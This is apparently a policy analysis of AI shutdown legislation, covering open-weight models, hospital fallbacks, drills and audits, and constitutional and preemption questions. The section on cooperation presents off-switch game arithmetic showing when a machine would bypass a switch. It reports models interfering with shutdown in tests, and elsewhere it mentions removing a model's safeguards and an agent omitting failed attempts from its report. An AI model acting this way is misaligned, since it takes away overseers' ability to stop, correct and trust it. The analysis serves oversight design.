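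The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a record showing buyers which models a product contains. It would help the government find legitimate companies in an emergency, but criminals wouldn't keep one. The chairs also cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from China's Zhipu builds cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. Users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

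Governments still have some control over downloaded models through access to computing power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that running an open-weight model at scale requires specialized chips, which are usually in large clusters that authorities can find. *The Closing Window*, however, says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster nobody monitors.

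Both can be right, because running one copy takes much less equipment than running a large operation. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, just enough to hold it. A criminal group could hide one server, but hiding 10,000 would be much harder, since they would draw roughly 100 megawatts. Authorities could therefore limit how widely people used a dangerous open-weight model, but they could not count on stopping every copy. Limiting the scale doesn't help much against harms that need only one copy, such as the model giving someone instructions for a biological weapon.

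Regulators can reliably stop an open-weight model only before its developer publishes the weights. A statute could require testing before release, with the safeguards removed, since users can remove them later. It would also have to bind foreign developers, and many of the leading ones are in China. A strict shutdown law could push customers toward open-weight models, because those who fear losing a hosted model without warning may prefer one that nobody else can switch off.

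### The harm from stopping

Hospitals have already experienced something like a sudden shutdown. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that scans of internet-connected systems detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

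The comparison with AI is imperfect. Staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand, whereas a hospital that lost an AI model would still have working computers. The researchers also measured failed services, not injuries to patients. But Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their systems, and that working without them is associated with more medical errors. The patient safety organization ECRI ranked unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems second on its list of health technology hazards for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, 2026).

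AI adds a staffing problem, because a hospital may come to rely on the time it saves. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* reports that a radiologist at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago could write an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds, and now takes about 45 seconds to check an AI draft. At those speeds, the radiologist completes 48 reports an hour without AI and 80 with it. A hospital staffed for 80 reports an hour would need two thirds more radiologist time as soon as the AI stopped. Manual work is also a poor fallback if doctors have lost practice at it. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are now looking for ways to preserve physicians' skills.

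When a utility shuts down an AI system, the order of the steps can matter more than the speed. Suppose somebody halts an AI system at a water plant while it is raising the chlorine dose. If the pump keeps following its last instruction, the dose stays too high. The plant needs an ordinary controller that returns the dose to a safe preset level and alerts an operator. On a power grid, supply must match demand at every moment, so another controller has to take over before the AI stops. Montana's first draft of its Right to Compute Act would have required such a fallback.

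Most other companies can tolerate an interruption, but some are more dependent than they realize. In *Grounded*, aicentral reports that after the June order, requests to Fable and Mythos returned an error message that pointed users to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 model. Opus 4.8 was a decent fallback for a customer who wanted help writing emails, but a company that had built its software around one model's abilities would first have to check that the replacement gave acceptable results. IANS reports that DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately but would need about six months to replace one embedded in a larger system.

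Arranging a second supplier is a sensible precaution, but that supplier may not have enough spare capacity for everyone who switches. Suppose one provider handles 40% of all requests and two rivals handle 30% each, with both rivals running at 80% of capacity. Each rival could take on another 7.5% of all requests, so together they could absorb 15%, well under half of the first provider's share. Hospitals and utilities would compete with recreational users for that capacity. A statute could require providers to give essential services priority during a shutdown.

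Simple software can also serve as a fallback. The consultancy Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) recommends returning to keyword search when a product's AI search fails. It was written after an ordinary technical failure ten days before the government's order. Such outages give companies regular practice at working without a model, but they are usually short. A company that can manage for an afternoon may still be unprepared for the 18 days that the June restrictions lasted.

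### Would the system cooperate?

A system that resists being stopped could defeat an otherwise well-designed switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a machine would have reason to allow a shutdown. The machine's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether a particular action would achieve that. It can act at once and bypass the off-switch, propose the action and let the human decide, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0 in the model.

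Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A perfectly informed human would allow the action when it was good and press the switch when it was bad. Deferring to that human is worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision prevents the loss of 20. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

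0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. If the human is wrong more often than that, a machine whose goal is to help would get better results by bypassing the switch.

Whether the machine should defer also depends on how confident it is. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring is better only when e is below about 9.5%. A completely certain machine would have no reason to defer to anyone who ever made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should keep machines suitably uncertain about what people want. They also accept that machines shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch.

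The fixed error rate in this example is a simplification. In the original paper, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the machine has more reason to defer to them on important decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the machine have different information, a helpful machine may sometimes avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

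A more basic limitation is that the game assumes the machine wants what is good for the human. Developers can't yet guarantee that their training produces such a machine. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published rules say its models must never resist shutdown, and that Microsoft proposed a similar rule for its own models in September. But a model might not follow these rules. Also in September, an international scientific panel concluded that stopping the Hugging Face attack gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

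A shutdown law therefore shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. It could require developers to keep the shutdown controls on separate machines that the model has no permission to use, and to test whether the model can reach them anyway. Better information for the people in charge would help in either case, because they would make fewer errors and a well-meaning model would then have more reason to defer to them.

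### Drills, deadlines and outside checks

A statute could require each covered developer to hold unannounced shutdown drills, including at night. The company would record when the warning appeared, when someone decided to shut the system down and when its last copy stopped running. If the decision took 40 minutes and the shutdown itself took five, faster software would hardly help, and the company should change who has the authority to decide. The AI Kill Switch Act as introduced requires no drills, so a company might discover such a delay only in a real emergency.

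Drills also have risks. In October 2011 Knight Capital ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. An AI developer could reduce these risks by starting with a small share of its servers and moving customers to a backup model before stopping the main one. It would still need an occasional full-scale drill, because some problems appear only when every customer moves at once.

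The deadline for a shutdown should depend on the danger. Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its orders, so it would have met a one-hour limit while losing an average of $10 million a minute. A statute could require a company to suspend a single agent within seconds of a specified warning sign and to halt a whole hosted model within minutes of deciding to. It could allow longer for systems that hospitals or utilities depend on, provided that the delay would not be too dangerous. The regulator should measure the time from the warning as well as from the decision, because otherwise a company could put off deciding and still meet the deadline.

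Knight's records also show why an outsider should check the results. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, the firm's compliance staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error, and nobody had caught it.

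The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about what the firm had lost every 70 seconds, and ordered it to hire an independent consultant. Knight chose and paid for the consultant, but SEC staff could object to the choice. An AI statute could require a similar review before anything goes wrong. Giving the regulator a veto would also address a weakness in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill by making it harder for developers to pick a lenient auditor.

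The auditor should test whether the company can find all the copies it controls. The auditor could start harmless test copies in different parts of the company's systems, without telling the staff who run the shutdown drill, and count how many the staff stop. If the auditor placed 60 copies at random and the staff stopped every one, the auditor could be 95% confident that the staff would miss fewer than about 5% of similar copies. The test wouldn't cover stolen or downloaded copies, and the audit report should say so.

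Hospitals and utilities would also need drills in which staff work a full shift without the AI, using the fallback. The regulator could compare how many patients hospitals treated or how steadily plants ran, and require more staff or a better backup if the results were unsafe.

The law would also have to cover restarting. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system could run again. A company under commercial pressure might restart a model before understanding the failure. Knight's technicians made a similar mistake when they changed software they hadn't diagnosed, which made their problem worse. A statute could require the company to identify the cause, show the auditor that the repair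 works, and restore access in stages, with lower automatic limits than before.

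## What limits do the Constitution and federal preemption set?

The Constitution would probably let Congress require an off-switch and authorize officials to order its use, if the law is reasonably clear and gives companies a prompt hearing. The current bills have weaknesses in both clarity and hearings, though most of these are easy to fix. Congress mostly decides whether states can go further than federal law, and by early December 2026 it had not passed any law displacing state AI rules.

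### Vague duties

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it prohibits, or if officials can enforce it however they like. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court rejected the prosecution of a St. Louis grocer under a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, because Congress had given no standard for judging a price. A statute that punished developers whenever their AI did "harm" would have the same defect, because nobody could tell in advance whether the developer of a useful model that sometimes gave bad medical advice was breaking the law.

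Courts are more lenient toward civil rules for businesses, which can consult lawyers and ask the regulator what a rule means. Federal appeals courts have upheld the general duty clause of workplace safety law by limiting it to hazards that a reasonable employer in the industry would have recognized. A duty to avoid harm would probably survive if it were limited in a similar way.

The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to defend where it treats a system's "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism as a reportable incident. Engineers can check a hidden action against their logs, but they often can't establish what a model intended. Suppose a coding agent reports that it fixed a bug but leaves out two failed attempts. The developer may not know whether the agent was hiding something or just writing a short summary, yet failing to report an incident could cost up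 to $2 million a day.

A challenge to the whole provision would probably fail, since the penalties are civil and the company gets a hearing before any fine. A company fined over the coding agent would have a much better case. Deleting the word "intention" would remove most of the problem, and the law would still cover hidden actions and capabilities.

A March 2026 ruling suggests how judges will approach such claims. xAI had challenged AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, partly because the law doesn't define "dataset". Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his decision. He observed that xAI used "dataset" with ease in its own complaint, and he thought the law's list of required topics was probably clear enough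 even though it wasn't exhaustive. The government could use that reasoning to defend the AI Kill Switch Act's open-ended list of examples of lost control.

### A shutdown before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, courts decide how much process is due by weighing three things: what the private party stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest in acting without the added procedure.

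In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterward. In 1908, the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which is closer to an AI shutdown, upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief, the government had to answer within five days, and courts could review the result.

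The AI Kill Switch Act also gives the government five days to answer a company's petition and lets the company go to a federal appeals court. Its procedure is therefore likely to survive a constitutional challenge, although an order with no expiry date would become harder to defend as the emergency faded.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more exposed to constitutional challenge. Even if a developer asked for a hearing on the first day of a provisional order, its model could be offline for 37 days before any judge saw the evidence. The secretary of commerce could take 30 days to decide and seven more to issue a final order or let the suspension lapse.

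The government would probably cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank officer's suspension. But a grand jury, an independent body, had already found reason to suspect that officer and indicted him. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act needs only the secretary's preliminary determination. The government's position would be stronger if an independent verifier had first referred the model to the secretary.

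The FRONTIER Act's limits on court review add to the problem, because they may bar a company's claim that the secretary retaliated against it for political reasons. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute must be very clear to prevent courts from hearing constitutional claims. A judge might therefore interpret the Act's limits narrowly, but Congress would do better to expressly allow prompt review.

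The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic involved even less procedure. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, despite the national security concerns. Had the June restrictions continued, Anthropic would have had a good argument for the same treatment. Winning would have entitled it to a fairer process, but it would not necessarily have gotten its models back.

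### Is a model's output speech?

Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. In the May 2025 ruling on Character Technologies' chatbot, the judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, but let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Users' rights may matter more than whether the output itself is protected, because people use chatbots to read, write and argue.

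In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such restrictions, so the government must have an important interest and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary. This test is easier to satisfy than the "compelling government interest" test in Montana's Right to Compute Act.

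A duty to be able to stop inference should easily survive a First Amendment challenge, since it doesn't restrict any message. An actual shutdown would burden users more, but *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would close TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern about China collecting users' data. A shutdown over a model's ability to attack computers would have a similar justification, if the evidence supported it.

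One clause in the AI Kill Switch Act could cause more trouble. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account or "use pattern" that DHS identifies as risking a violation of the model's terms of service. If a company's terms ban political campaigning, for example, DHS could flag accounts that are writing leaflets against immigration raids. A demand to suspend those accounts would single out speech for its content, and courts would almost certainly reject it. Congress could avoid this by limiting DHS to serious crimes and covered incidents and leaving companies to enforce their own terms.

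### Compelled disclosures and trade secrets

A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets the government require factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's products if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. *Central Hudson* (1980) set a stricter test for regulating commercial speech, under which the government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

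Bernal applied *Central Hudson* to AB 2013. He found that consumers could use information about training data to judge whether a model suited their needs, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would, because further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use. Swift (2026) describes the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. At the hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

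The result will also matter for safety frameworks. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to take positions on contested subjects. A requirement to publish an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe is easier to challenge than a requirement to publish a fact, such as how many minutes it takes to halt every hosted copy of the model. Drafters should therefore require test results and procedures where they can.

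xAI also argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Much depends on whether the company had good reason to expect secrecy, for example because the government had promised it. Bernal accepted that training data might be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its data or methods were uniquely sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, which would weaken such a claim further.

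A takings claim against a shutdown order would also be hard to win. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia make landowners cut down cedar trees that carried a disease threatening nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees' lost value. A temporary shutdown that preserves a model's weights is milder than destroying property. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would destroy some systems, so their developers would have a stronger claim, particularly if they had built the systems legally. Even then, the usual remedy is money, so a successful claim might make the law expensive without blocking it.

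### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6–3 to uphold Congress's delegation of power to set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies.

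The AI Kill Switch Act would give DHS broad power to update the bill's coverage every year, but it probably gives DHS enough guidance to survive a constitutional challenge under current law. The bill lists factors for DHS to consider, including small businesses' costs, and exempts companies that offer systems only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. Congress could make a challenge even less likely to succeed by requiring DHS to cover only systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

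The major questions doctrine, which Legion LegalTech invoked against the June letter, limits how broadly agencies can read their powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it and found that Congress had not clearly authorized a rule that would have shifted much of the country's electricity generation away from coal. The doctrine is a much smaller obstacle to a bill that expressly authorizes shutdowns. But if DHS used its annual update to cover every shop that uses a chatbot, a court could reasonably doubt that Congress had meant to allow it.

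Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The AI Kill Switch Act does that for "covered entity" and "covered technology", but not for "covered incident". DHS could therefore explain what it thinks "concealment" means, but a court wouldn't have to agree. Congress should either define the term more precisely or let DHS do so by rule.

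### The White House and state laws

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts can find implied preemption when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A president can't preempt state law simply by announcing a policy.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 therefore relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to list onerous laws within 90 days. The list was still overdue in May, according to National Law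 Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Senator Brian Schatz and five colleagues introduced a bill in March to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026).

The order's legal basis is thin. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. States can also argue that only Congress may attach new conditions to money it has already granted. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring to the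 commission. By late November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led a court to rule against a state AI law. The Justice Department had sued over Colorado's original law, but the state replaced it before a court ruled.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considers burdensome. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026), the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and decide how their own agencies buy AI. The recommendations are not binding, but if Congress adopted them, a state probably couldn't require developers to build an off-switch, though it could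 still require one in software it bought.

Congress has rejected broader attempts at preemption. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congressional leaders then tried to add preemption to that year's defense bill, but that attempt also failed, according to Jones (2026), in *Statement*.

### What section 9 would displace

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the White House's proposal. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors, and enforce laws that don't target AI developers. A June draft would have frozen state laws for three years, but section 9 has no end date.

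The word "new" is ambiguous. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A state could argue that SB 53 was already in force, so its obligations aren't new. Judges would look first at the text, and it would be careless to let the survival of three major laws depend on how they read that word.

Shutdown isn't on the list, so a state could apparently require developers to maintain an off-switch. But section 9 would probably stop the state from requiring developers to have an outside auditor test the switch, publish their shutdown plans, or report when the switch fails. The state would therefore lose the best ways to check whether developers complied. It could still send its own inspectors if it had any who understood the systems, though developers might argue that this also counts as an outside audit.

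The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause binds federal officials but not states. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model after the commerce secretary had decided to let it keep running, the developer could still argue that the order obstructed federal policy. The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause displacing state law, so it would displace a state law only if the two conflicted.

### A floor or a ceiling

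A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling stops states from requiring more. Suppose Congress required developers to be able to halt every hosted copy of a model within one hour, and California wanted ten minutes. Under a floor, developers would have to meet California's limit. Under a ceiling, one hour would be enough everywhere. If another state allowed two hours, developers would still have to meet the one-hour federal limit in either case.

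It will often be harder to tell which law is stricter. If California set a ten-minute limit but required no drills, while federal law allowed an hour and required a yearly drill, each law would be stricter in one respect. Congress could solve this by specifying that the laws be compared one requirement at a time, so that developers had to meet the ten-minute limit and also hold the drill. But even if federal law set only a minimum, it would still override a state law that made it impossible to comply with both. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve a model's weights after a shutdown order, so a state couldn't make the company delete them.

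In November, Democrats who work on AI moved toward treating federal standards as a floor that states could exceed. Representative Ted Lieu said he would reject a bill that treated them as a ceiling, and he is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). He doesn't oppose preemption in principle. On November 9 he asked industry whether it wanted the federal government to regulate AI or "50 states to do it".

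Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, released a new outline on November 19 that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the bill and preempt weaker ones. She had not published the bill text by late November. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

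### One national rule or many

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for a single AI standard across all 50 states. At a debate on December 1, he warned that states might define AI products differently and that the cost of complying could drive small companies out of some states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use (Broadband Breakfast (2026), in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

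The cost argument is stronger for everyday uses of AI than for frontier safety. A small company that sells hiring software may struggle with 20 different notice rules, but a developer with $500 million in revenue can afford to comply with three similar safety laws. A better argument for federal law is that it would protect people in states that have no such laws. Trahan's June proposal would also have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard, so that enforcement didn't depend on the federal government alone (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)).

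Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can test approaches for Congress to copy. He criticized a proposed three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." In Roll Call (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly objected that the June draft would stop states from responding to new harms. Their argument has some support, since the FRONTIER Act's framework and incident-reporting duties resemble those in SB 53, and its yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois.

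However, the effects of state experiments with hosted models are hard to keep within one state. If California made a developer install a faster off-switch, people in Ohio would also benefit, at little extra cost. If California ordered the model shut down, the developer could try to block only Californians, but if the order required halting the servers, hospitals in Ohio might lose the model too. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. These spillovers favor a federal floor for the duty to build and test an off-switch, and a single federal process for ordering a national shutdown. States could keep the power to restrict a model within their borders.

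A federal floor that protects stricter state rules will need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but an override takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.
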